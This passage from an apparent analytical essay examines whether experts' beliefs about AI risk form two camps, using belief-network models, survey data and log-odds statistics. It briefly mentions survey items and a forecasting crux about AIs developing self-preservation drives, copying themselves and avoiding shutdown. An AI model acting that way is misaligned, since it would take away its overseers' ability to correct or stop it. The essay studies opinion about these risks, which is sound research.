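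A change may also spread better if it starts with a belief that matters to the person. In *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025), a language model asked people for a strongly held attitude and the belief at the centre of it. It then wrote factual arguments against either that belief or another relevant one that the person had not mentioned. Both kinds of argument weakened the belief they addressed, and the effect lasted at least a week. Arguments against the central belief changed the attitude more, and for longer. This fits a network whose links differ from person to person. An experiment that gives everyone the same argument would partly miss those differences.

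### Does inconsistency drive change?

Besides changing one belief to see whether related beliefs followed, Coppock and Green tried pointing out a contradiction directly. Many people said they wanted a smaller government with fewer services, then asked for more spending on education. The researchers told a random half of the inconsistent respondents about the conflict and asked everyone about five other areas of spending. Being told made people who preferred small government less keen on spending in those areas, by 0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1 among 299 people on Mechanical Turk and by 0.15 among 609 on Lucid. Too few inconsistent people preferred large government to give a clear result for that group.

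This supports the assumption that conflict between beliefs matters only when people notice it. It also suggests that criticism may be another source of consistent opinions. Coppock and Green propose that politicians and activists hold opinions that fit together because colleagues and commentators criticize them when they contradict themselves. Keskintürk's cue, which mentioned a possible link without accusing anyone of contradiction, had no clear effect. Participants who were told of their own contradiction may simply have wanted to look consistent to the researchers.

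In *Using a cognitive network model of moral and social beliefs to explain belief change*, Dalege and van der Does (2022) tested whether people resolve inconsistencies without anyone pointing them out. They followed 979 people from a nationally representative sample for about a month, asking them four times about genetically modified food or childhood vaccines. The questions covered 20 beliefs, including whether the technology was natural, whether it benefited children, and what doctors, friends and journalists thought of its safety. Between the second and third surveys, most participants read a message about safety that quoted the US National Academies, while control groups read no message.

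The researchers estimated the links between the 20 beliefs and calculated each person's dissonance as the distance between linked beliefs, weighted by the strength of the link. People with more dissonance before the message changed their average belief more by the third set of answers (correlation 0.24) and over the following ten days or so (0.13). Dissonance in a particular belief also predicted change in that belief (correlations 0.23 and 0.19). Average dissonance fell by 0.31 standard deviations during the session in which people read the messages, then stayed level.

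A correlation of 0.24 means that dissonance accounts for about 6% of the variation in how much people changed. The correlation was just as strong in the control groups, so the message does not explain why inconsistent people changed more. A model with an internal pressure toward consistency predicts this result, but careless answering would produce it too. Someone who answers partly at random gives scattered answers, which count as dissonant, and gives different answers the next time, which count as change. Carelessness alone less easily explains the fall in average dissonance, although people may answer more carefully the second time they see the same questions.

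The messages had little effect on opinion. Some framings of the message about genetically modified food produced slightly more acceptance than no message, but the framings about vaccines did not differ detectably from the control. Over the whole study, 38% of participants moved towards scepticism on average. Dalege and van der Does call this a backlash, but about half of the people in the control groups, who read no message, also moved that way.

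The study also measured dissonance by the distance between beliefs, whereas the models use their product, which rewards extreme beliefs. The results therefore support a pull towards agreement but not the push towards extremes that models with graded beliefs need to produce two camps.

### Sudden jumps and hysteresis

The models also predict that strong consistency pressure will produce sudden jumps and hysteresis. The catastrophe model that van der Maas, Kolstein and van der Pligt fitted to political attitudes in 2003 makes both predictions, but a good fit to many people's positions mainly shows how those positions are distributed. To see a jump, researchers have to follow the same person while the evidence changes, and they also have to reverse the evidence to see hysteresis.

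*Mapping Individual Level Belief Systems* (Cassario and Brandt, 2024) measured the same people's political attitudes three times over about four weeks. Most attitudes stayed the same, but a minority changed. An entrenched network would produce this pattern, but we would also expect it if most people received no new information that month. The study did not test whether the attitudes that changed jumped from one side to the other without passing through moderate positions. Dalege and van der Does reported average changes, which could hide a few large reversals among many small shifts.

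A direct test could give people a series of reports that become steadily more favourable to a claim and then steadily less favourable, asking for their view after each one. If there is hysteresis, their views should lag behind the reports in both directions. Some delay would also occur because people dislike contradicting an answer they have just given. The models' distinctive prediction is that the delay grows as people care more about the subject and disappears among those who care little, so the experiment would need both kinds of people. Coppock and Green, Dalege and van der Does, and Cassario and Brandt all followed people for weeks, but none reversed the evidence.

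### Links between people and links inside one mind

Most estimated networks come from a single survey, so a link in them shows only that people who hold one belief tend to hold the other. This may reveal little about what happens when one person changes their mind, as the invented answers below show. Three people rate their support for higher taxes and for gun control from 1 to 7, once a year for four years.

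| Person | Higher taxes | Gun control |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1, 3, 1, 3 |
| Ben | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 3, 5, 3, 5 |
| Carla | 5, 5, 7, 7 | 5, 7, 5, 7 |

A survey in any one of the four years would find a correlation of 1 between the two issues, but within each person the correlation over time is zero. If we persuaded Anna to support higher taxes, we could infer nothing about her view on gun control, even though a network estimated from any single year would link the two issues as strongly as possible.

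Brandt and Morgan (2022), in *Between-Person Methods Provide Limited Insight About Within-Person Belief Systems*, used data that followed people in the Netherlands and the United States over time to compare how beliefs are related across people with how they change together within a person. Data from a single survey mix the two, and researchers can't separate them afterwards. In Grossmann's interview, Brandt says that the correlations from one survey closely resemble those between people's average positions over ten years. These correlations show where society divides, not how a person who changed their mind on one issue would move on another. Voelkle and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a unified framework*, list common reasons why relationships across people differ from those within a person, including subgroups within a population and trends over time.

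Brandt's solution, in *Measuring the Belief System of a Person* (2022), was to ask people how their own beliefs are connected. People imagine supporting one position and rate how likely they would be to support another. Repeating this for every pair among about ten positions takes 70 to 100 ratings and gives a separate network for each person. In the interview, Brandt reports that people tend to hold similar positions on issues they see as connected. Telling people that their party supported an unfamiliar farm subsidy also created links between the subsidy and their other attitudes.

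The ratings may partly describe which opinions people have seen go together in politics. Someone who has noticed that supporters of gun control usually support higher taxes can report that link even if neither opinion influences the other in their own mind. Brandt accepts that the ratings probably mix observed links with people's own, but argues that people learn many of their own links by observing which opinions go together. Political knowledge correlates only moderately with the ratings, at about 0.3 as Brandt recalls.

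Cassario and Brandt used the task in four studies of 387 to 1,156 Americans each. People more engaged in politics had denser networks, as the group surveys had suggested, but the difference between the least and most engaged was modest, about 14% of the range of density. Attitudes with many strong links were also more stable. In a study that measured attitudes twice, a week apart, a person's earlier position predicted their later one with a slope of 0.76 for well-connected attitudes and 0.59 for poorly connected ones.

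The density of the whole network had no effect on stability in the one-week study (0.03), which covered three attitudes, but a large effect in the three-wave study (0.52), which covered 13. Cassario and Brandt think the attitudes in the second study may have mattered more to people. The evidence for the connectivity hypothesis is therefore less consistent for individuals than in the American election data. People who choose high numbers for every pair also get a dense network, whatever they think about politics.

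Individual networks also differ in ways that group networks hide. Attitudes to the political parties were the most connected on average, but about a third of people had something else at the centre, such as a particular policy or a value. An argument aimed at the average network's central belief would miss theirs.

Defenders of group networks reply that links between attitudes across a group are usually positively related to links within each person, even if the two are not the same. The models give a reason to expect this, because similar links in everyone's mind would also produce correlations across the population. Dalege and van der Does make this assumption explicitly and report evidence for it. They also removed stable differences between individuals before estimating their network, which partly answers Brandt and Morgan's objection. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt provide independent support.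 They changed one attitude, and a network estimated from a group predicted which other attitudes would move. Those predictions should have failed if group links were unrelated to influence within people.

A positive relationship is enough to predict which beliefs are neighbours, but predicting two camps also requires knowing how strong the links are. Suppose the estimate of βω from a group network of ten beliefs is 0.16, but half of that comes from stable differences between people rather than from beliefs influencing each other. The value within each person is then 0.08, which is below the threshold, so each person's attitude has a single peak in the middle.

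## Surveys of AI experts: which beliefs go together, and are there two peaks?

Experts' beliefs about AI are only loosely correlated, and none of the main surveys shows that experts divide into two camps. Most respondents give catastrophe a low probability, and a long tail give it a much higher one. Whether that tail contains a second peak depends on who answers, how the question is worded, and whether the answers are plotted as percentages or as log-odds, a scale that spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1.

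### Tools and agents

Field emailed 1,090 people who work on machine learning, and about a tenth of them answered. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The safety researchers came largely from the Cambridge fellowship during which Field ran the survey. Field collected the answers in 2024 or early 2025.

Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field drew the statements from 42 interviews in which AI researchers responded to the standard arguments for existential risk. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives the share who agreed, the mean rating, the standard deviation (SD) and the mean for each of three professions.

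| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Mean | SD | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 2.98 | 1.31 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may deserve moral concern | 57% | 3.34 | 1.17 | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 2.54 | 1.18 | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.06 | 1.07 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
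| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 3.13 | 1.19 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.76 | 1.32 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.39 | 1.03 | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.17 | 1.18 | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | 77% | 3.92 | 1.13 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

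Only 9% of respondents were safety researchers, and there seem to have been seven of them, since their averages are all multiples of one-seventh. Comparisons with so small a group are tentative, but the professions differ more about risk than about agency. Safety researchers and academics are 1.7 points apart on whether risks are overstated, but less than 0.4 apart on whether AI will develop drives of its own.

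Field then drew a network, linking two statements if the answers to them had a statistically significant correlation of at least 0.25. The statements formed two groups. In the "controllable tool" group, people who thought that AIs would be tools also tended to think that risks are overstated and that we can turn AIs off. In the "uncontrollable agent" group, people who expected AIs to have drives for self-preservation also tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Answers also varied with whether and when people wanted AGI. Those who said we should never build it averaged 1.8 on the statement about turning AIs off, compared with 3.4 for those who wanted it soon.

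A correlation of 0.25 is modest. If two yes-or-no questions each split people evenly, it lets you correctly guess a person's second answer from their first 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The network also groups statements rather than people, so the same two groups would appear even if experts formed a single bell curve from "tool" to "agent", with most near the middle.

Many respondents hold a mixture of the two views. Since 43% agreed that risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both, although Field puts the two statements in opposite groups. The statements don't strictly contradict each other, but someone under strong pressure to take a side would be unlikely to endorse both. The statement about moral concern for AIs barely correlated with the others.

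Field describes two distinct worldviews but reports no test for two peaks. The published standard deviations give a partial answer. An even spread across the five answers would give a standard deviation of 1.41, and an even split between the two extremes would give 2. The reported values run from 1.03 to 1.32, so experts did not gather at the two ends of the scale. They could still have gathered at 2 and 4, since an even split between those answers gives a standard deviation of 1.

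The answers to one statement, "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", must have a dip. The figures fit a split of 23%, 23%, 19%, 25% and 10%, from strongly disagree to strongly agree, and every other split that fits also has more than one peak. But the dip could be as small as three people, which is far too few to tell from chance. The answers on whether AGI is too far away come close to the same pattern, and most of the other statements fit a single peak.

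### Does knowing the arguments explain concern?

Field also asked how well people knew four ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew this idea well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew it better were less inclined to say that risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

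Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers, and the causation could run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety.

The survey included a small experiment in which each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three texts, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that advanced technology is dangerous. The fourth was a *Wired* article on AI misuse that did not mention AGI or existential risk. On average, participants became slightly more concerned, but the change could have been due to chance, and which text they read made little difference.

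Field takes this as a sign of robust and coherent worldviews, but the evidence for that is weak. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. Comparing only final answers, two groups of that size would have to differ by about 0.7 of a point for the difference to stand out from chance. Few people change their minds that much after reading for less than five minutes, whether or not their beliefs reinforce one another.

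Field didn't ask directly about takeoff speed or alignment difficulty. The statements about turning AIs off and about emerging drives are the closest, but someone could expect alignment to be hard and still think that an off switch works. So the survey gives some evidence that views on agency go together with views on risk, but none on whether views on takeoff, alignment and agency all go together.

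### Groups chosen for disagreeing

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, covers more of the argument with far fewer people. The 11 sceptics had each put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament. The researchers expected the 11 concerned participants to put the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years, above 10%. The table gives the participants' estimates of the chance of such a catastrophe at the start and end of the project, which ran through April and May 2023.

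| Group | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical, start | 0.1% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptical, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, or a fifth, nearly all because concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of the six who did so cited the response of governments and the public to AI, and only one clearly cited a better understanding of a disputed point. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so the remaining disagreement was not simply due to a failure to listen.

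Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", questions due to be answered by 2030 whose answers would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will find that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Most of the disagreement therefore doesn't come from different forecasts about the next few years. The cruxes that mattered most to the concerned group involved alignment, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

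The two sides agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant tasks by 2100 (medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). For a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including mass death and a collapse in well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The researchers also trace the gap to different expectations about how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

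The researchers chose people who disagreed and left out a well-populated middle, so the gap between the groups is not evidence of two peaks. The median answer in the largest survey of AI researchers is 5%, and a person who gave it would have fitted neither group. Even with this selection, the groups' answers nearly met by the end, when the most worried sceptic said 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group said 2.4%.

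Recruiting people by their estimate of risk also makes their other beliefs look linked. Suppose everyone's credence in each of fast takeoff, hard alignment and agentic AI is either 20% or 80%, independently of the other two, and people multiply the three to estimate the risk. Someone with three high credences gets 51%, with two 13%, with one 3%, and with none 0.8%. If researchers then invite equal numbers of people from above 10% and below 1%, every sceptic will have a credence of 20% on every question, while the concerned group will average 65%. Any two of the beliefs will correlate at about 0.47 in this sample, although they are uncorrelated in the whole population.

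### Two scales for the same answers

Surveys that did not recruit people for disagreeing are better evidence about the overall shape of opinion, but the shape depends on whether answers are plotted as probabilities or as log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), so 50% has log-odds of 0, 5% has −2.9, 0.1% has −6.9 and one in a million has −13.8. The last two probabilities are almost the same, but their log-odds are further apart than those of 5% and 95%.

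Changing the scale can create or remove a peak. Suppose people's log-odds form a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 3. If we convert their answers to percentages, 23% of people fall below 10%, another 23% fall above 90%, and only about 5% fall between 40% and 50%. The answers have one peak in log-odds but two in percentages. If instead half of a group says one in a million and the other half says 1%, the answers have two peaks in log-odds but only one in percentages, near zero.

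In the adversarial collaboration, whether the sceptics or the concerned participants look more divided depends on whether their answers are measured in percentages or log-odds. At the start, the concerned group's answers spanned 61 percentage points and the sceptics' spanned 3. In log-odds, the concerned answers spanned about 4 units and the sceptical ones about 17. The gap between the two groups' medians closed by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log-odds, from 5.8 to 5.3.

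### The shape of wider surveys

The wider surveys asked different people about different things. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI alignment, surveyed people who research long-term AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with domain experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term predictions. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed authors at leading AI conferences in autumn 2023. Organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, surveyed attendees in February 2026.

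| Survey | Respondents | Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, May 2021 | 44 | Future drastically worse because AI does not do what its deployers intend | 30% | 40% |
| Tournament, 2022 | 29 AI experts | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | not given |
| Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | not given |
| AI Impacts, autumn 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment from AI | 5% | 16.2% |
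| Summit, February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

Where both the mean and the median are available, the mean is well above the median because a minority of high answers pulls it up. This skew does not imply a second peak. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives both figures for the AI Impacts survey, and Field adds that about 40% of the respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. A single bell curve in log-odds, centred on 5% with a standard deviation of about 2.4, would reproduce all of this, with a mean of 16% and 38% of people above 10%. But a population in which 60% of people say 5% and 40% say 33% would fit just as well, and it has two peaks whether plotted as probabilities or log-odds. Distinguishing these two possibilities requires the individual answers.

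Individual answers from the tournament show wide disagreement but no clear second peak. Half of the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI below 0.38%, so on a percentage scale most of their answers form a single cluster near zero. In log-odds the same answers are spread very widely, because the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. The AI experts' answers were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale from about one in a thousand to near certainty, apart from two much lower ones.

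Some of that spread may be an artefact of very small probabilities. Nobody can check whether events a forecaster rates at one in a billion happen that often, and the choice between one in a million and one in a billion may be arbitrary. On a log-odds scale, though, those two answers are about as far apart as 3% and 97%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion between specialists and superforecasters did little to change either group's views, although the organizers paid people to share their best arguments. The two groups often agreed about near-term AI developments, so their short-term forecasts were only loosely related to their long-term fears.

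Bensinger's respondents worked in a much narrower field, but their published answers to the question in the table still run from 2% to 96%, with no gap of more than 10 points between adjacent answers. The five respondents from Bensinger's own institute averaged 80%, while those who named another employer averaged 28%. In a larger sample, a cluster like that could produce a second peak that reflects where people work.

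The respondents' comments are a reason to be careful about treating a single number as a person's credence. One respondent answered 50% but added that on a narrower reading of the question it would be more like 15%. Another answered 56% but would have said 38% if the question was meant literally. If one person's answer can change that much depending on what the question means, some of the difference between people's answers must come from reading it differently.

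The closest thing to a second peak comes from the Summit on Existential Security. Answers were most common between 20% and 29%, but there was another cluster at 50% and above, and nine people said 70% or more. Converting the answers to log-odds reduces the skew but doesn't remove it. The lower quartile (14%) is 11 percentage points below the median and the upper quartile (50%) is 25 points above it, or 0.7 and 1.1 in log-odds. The second cluster is small enough to be chance, and people sometimes say 50% when they mean that they don't know. The respondents also already work on existential risk, so their answers don't show whether AI experts in general have two peaks.

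The summit survey also found that people who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher chance of catastrophe, but the correlation between expected year and risk was weak (−0.25). That is about as strong as the links in Field's network, and with a correlation this weak, many people could expect AGI soon without being very worried.

### Who answers, and what they are asked

Selection affects all of these distributions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some AI researchers complained that the AI Impacts survey leaned towards alarm, and pointed out that funders linked to effective altruism had partly paid for the group's work. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the domain experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. If worried people are more likely to answer such surveys, the results will overstate how many experts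 give high estimates. The effect can be strong. The audience at a public event at Harvard, asked almost the same question as the AI Impacts respondents, gave a mean of 50.5% and a median in the band from 40% to 60%.

The form of the question can matter even more than the sample. When members of the public in the 2022 tournament gave the total risk of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When others gave it as odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, the median was less than one in ten million. Experts' answers may depend less on the form of the question. Still, another 2021 survey of people who work on AI risk had them choose from a list of 33 probabilities, of which 14 were below 10% and only two were above 90%. Their median answer was 10%, compared with 30% in Bensinger's survey, which let people write any number.

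How a survey defines "catastrophe" affects the answers just as much. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, according to *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the same study. Other experts surveyed in mid-2026 put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1% or less. Pooling these answers without accounting for the definitions would produce two peaks that don't reflect any disagreement.

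### What 2026 has added

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces the best source of recent answers, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. It surveys the same people repeatedly, so the results can show whether individuals change their minds.

Experts' views have moved gradually so far. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 with answers from April and May 2026. The panellists forecast how much AI will matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% changed their forecast by no more than one point, 15% raised it by more than that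 and 11% lowered it by more than that.

The answers to this question have one clear peak. In 2026, 53% of the experts who answered both times thought level 8 the most likely, up from 38%, so opinion has been converging on the middle of the upper range instead of splitting. But the question is only about the size of AI's impact, so someone who expects AI to cure most diseases could give the same answer as someone who expects it to cause a disaster.

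In a later round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute came closer to measuring a link between two beliefs. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts gave two estimates of the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period, once supposing that AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and once supposing that it progresses rapidly enough to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

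| Before the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are medians, so they can't show whether opinion has two peaks. They do show how much the typical expert thinks a change of mind about progress should change their estimate of risk. A rise from 2% to 10% is 1.7 in log-odds, roughly a third of the final distance between the sceptical and concerned medians in 2023. The comparison is rough because the 2023 question was about a worse catastrophe, but it suggests that disagreement about the speed of progress could explain some, but not most, of the gap between the two sides. The forecasters link faster progress to higher risk because it leaves less time to adapt, and that reasoning doesn't depend on pressure for consistency.

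Rapid progress by 2030 is also different from fast takeoff, which begins only at human-level AI. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier Forecasting Research Institute round that came closer to that subject. The institute designed that round around the idea that AI systems might speed up AI research enough to cause an explosion in capabilities.

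Forecasts about agents can go out of date within weeks. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, based on how long a human expert would take. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the April round opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and on 8 May, before the round closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. On 12 June, two days after the next round closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models.

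Field's respondents answered before any of this happened, and it may have changed how many of them would now describe future AIs as tools without goals. The panel's rising forecasts of impact don't show whether it did, because a more powerful tool would raise those forecasts as much as an agent would.

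## Other ways linked beliefs can look like two camps

Experts who expect AI to have goals of its own tend to worry more about catastrophe, but that doesn't show they feel pressure to be consistent. Credences are also correlated when people reason correctly from one question to the next, when a single background attitude shapes all of a person's answers, or when people learn mainly from those who already agree with them. Only some of these processes divide opinion in two. Even a single broad spread of opinion can look like two camps on a percentage scale.

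### Coherent credences

Let a be a person's credence that advanced AI will be agentic. Their credence that alignment is hard should then follow from the law of total probability:

P(hard) = P(hard | agent) · a + P(hard | not agent) · (1 − a)

P(hard | agent) is how likely the person thinks it is that alignment would be hard if AI turned out to be agentic. If this is 0.7, and the same probability for AI that is only a tool is 0.2, the formula becomes P(hard) = 0.2 + 0.5a. Someone who gives agency a 20% chance should then give hard alignment a 30% chance, and someone who gives agency 80% should give hard alignment 60%.

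If everyone shares these two conditional credences, the answers to the two questions correlate perfectly across people. But the distribution of P(hard) is the distribution of a, shifted and narrowed to half its width, so if a has one peak, P(hard) does too. Nobody's credence in hard alignment can fall below 20% or rise above 70%, so in this example coherence keeps people away from the extremes.

Real people would disagree about the conditional probabilities. Suppose a averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the two conditional probabilities vary independently around 0.7 and 0.2 with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.1. The correlation between the two credences drops to about 0.72, and it would drop further if people disagreed more about how much agency matters. Perfectly coherent people could therefore produce correlations as modest as those in Field's survey.

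Disagreement about the conditionals can also divide opinion by itself. If everyone gives agency 50%, but half the group uses conditionals of 0.9 and 0.4 while the other half uses 0.3 and 0.1, their credences in hard alignment will be 65% and 20%. The group then forms two clusters on alignment even though everyone agrees about agency.

In coherent reasoning, as in an attitude network, a change in either of two linked beliefs affects the other. Suppose someone with a = 0.5, and so a 45% credence in hard alignment, sees a result that is twice as likely if alignment is hard as if it is not. Their credence in hard alignment should rise to 62%, and their credence in agency from 50% to 59%, because hard alignment is more likely with agency than without it. The updating should stop there, because passing the change back along the link would count the same result twice.

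The Ising formula can describe a coherent forecaster. For the two linked beliefs about meat, with β = 1, it gave 44% to each matching combination and 6% to each conflicting one. If we read these figures as a forecaster's probabilities for how the world will turn out, the forecaster thinks the two claims are probably both true or both false, and gives each a 50% chance of being true. If the forecaster learned that one was true, they would raise their probability for the other to 88%. In a population of such forecasters, the estimates for each claim would have a single peak at 50%, however strongly the forecasters thought the claims were linked.

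### One wide spread on two scales

Converting log-odds to percentages can create a second peak, and there is an exact condition for when it does. Suppose a person's log-odds, x, follow a bell curve across a population, centred on 0 with standard deviation σ. Statisticians call the resulting distribution of probabilities logit-normal. It appears throughout statistics, although *Inferential applications of the moments of the logit-normal distribution* (Holmes, Arps and Reale, 2026) describes it as poorly studied.

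A small step in probability covers much more of the log-odds scale near 0 or 1 than near 50%. The exact factor is 1/(p(1 − p)), which equals 4cosh²(x/2), where the hyperbolic cosine, cosh, is a U-shaped function with its lowest point at zero. To find how densely people are packed at a given probability, we multiply the height of the bell curve by this factor:

density ∝ exp(−x²/(2σ²)) · cosh²(x/2)

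The bell curve favours the middle and the cosh term favours the ends. Taking logarithms and setting the slope to zero gives the positions of the peaks and dips:

x/σ² = tanh(x/2)

Zero always solves this equation. Near zero, the right-hand side has a slope of 1/2 and the left-hand side a slope of 1/σ², so there are two other solutions only if 1/σ² is less than 1/2. The distribution therefore has two peaks when the variance σ² is greater than 2, which Vila, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove in *Unit-log-symmetric models* (2022). With σ = 2, the other solutions are x = ±3.83, so the peaks are at about 2% and 98%.

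The table gives the percentage of people whose credence falls in each band. The bands above 50% mirror those below.

| σ | 0–10% | 10–20% | 20–30% | 30–40% | 40–50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 11.6 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| 1.41 | 6.0 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 13.6 | 10.8 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 23.2 | 9.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 5.4 |

Each row comes from a single bell curve in log-odds, but the last row would look like two camps if charted in percentages.

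The condition for the peaks is the mean-field equation in another form. Writing m for x/σ² gives m = tanh(σ²m/2), where half the variance replaces the combined pull of a person's other beliefs. When the bell curve is centred on μ instead of 0, μ/2 replaces the outside influence, βτ. The match is exact, so the ranges of evidence at which both positions of a ten-belief network are stable are also the ranges of median credence at which a population has two peaks. For example, a combined pull of 1.8 corresponds to a variance of 3.6, and a population with that variance has two peaks if its median is between 31% and 69%.

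Yet nobody in this population needs to hold more than one belief. In 2021, Finnemann and colleagues knew of no measured critical point between order and disorder in psychology. If researchers looked for one in credences and saw a single peak split in two, the cause might only be that log-odds had spread out. Plotting the answers in log-odds would test this, because peaks caused by the probability scale would merge into one.

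The scale effect probably doesn't explain much about existing surveys of AI experts, because most of the answers are low. A bell curve with a median of 5% and σ = 2.4 fits the published AI Impacts figures, but a curve with that spread has two peaks only if its median is between 8% and 92%. This one has a single peak, very close to zero. At the Summit on Existential Security, the quartiles suggest a σ of about 1.35, which is too small to produce two peaks whatever the median. If the small cluster of high answers there is real, it needs another explanation.

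The result also depends on assuming that log-odds follow a bell curve. Vila and colleagues show that if log-odds follow a Student t distribution, which has more extreme values than a bell curve, people pile up at 0% and 100% however small the spread. With a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp point in the middle, people also pile up at both ends once σ exceeds √2, but the central peak remains. Some forecasters give one-in-a-million answers, which makes heavy tails like these quite plausible.

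### One hidden cause or many links

If a general attitude towards technology shaped people's answers on takeoff, alignment and agency, those answers would correlate in a survey even if they had no effect on one another. The survey results would not distinguish this population from one in which each belief influences the others.

In *An Introduction to Network Psychometrics*, Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues (2018) show this for a network in which every belief is linked equally to every other. S is again the sum of a person's beliefs. With no outside influence, the probability of any set of answers is proportional to exp(βωS²/2). This expression equals the average of exp(θS) when θ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance βω. Since exp(θS) is a product with one factor for each belief, the beliefs are independent once we know θ.

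The network therefore gives exactly the same distribution of answers as a simpler process in which each person has a hidden value θ and accepts or rejects each statement independently, with odds of exp(2θ) to 1 in favour of accepting. Psychologists have long used this simpler process, called the Rasch model, to describe exam results, with θ as the pupil's ability.

For the two to match, θ must have a particular distribution across people, proportional to

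exp(−θ²/(2βω)) · cosh(θ)ᴺ

where N is the number of beliefs. This is again a bell curve multiplied by a power of cosh, and it has two peaks when βωN is greater than 1. For ten beliefs, that means a βω above 0.1. At βω = 0.2, the peaks of θ are at about ±1.92, where a person accepts each statement 98% or 2% of the time. A population with this hidden cause would give the same answers as the ten-belief network at that setting, although its beliefs never influence one another.

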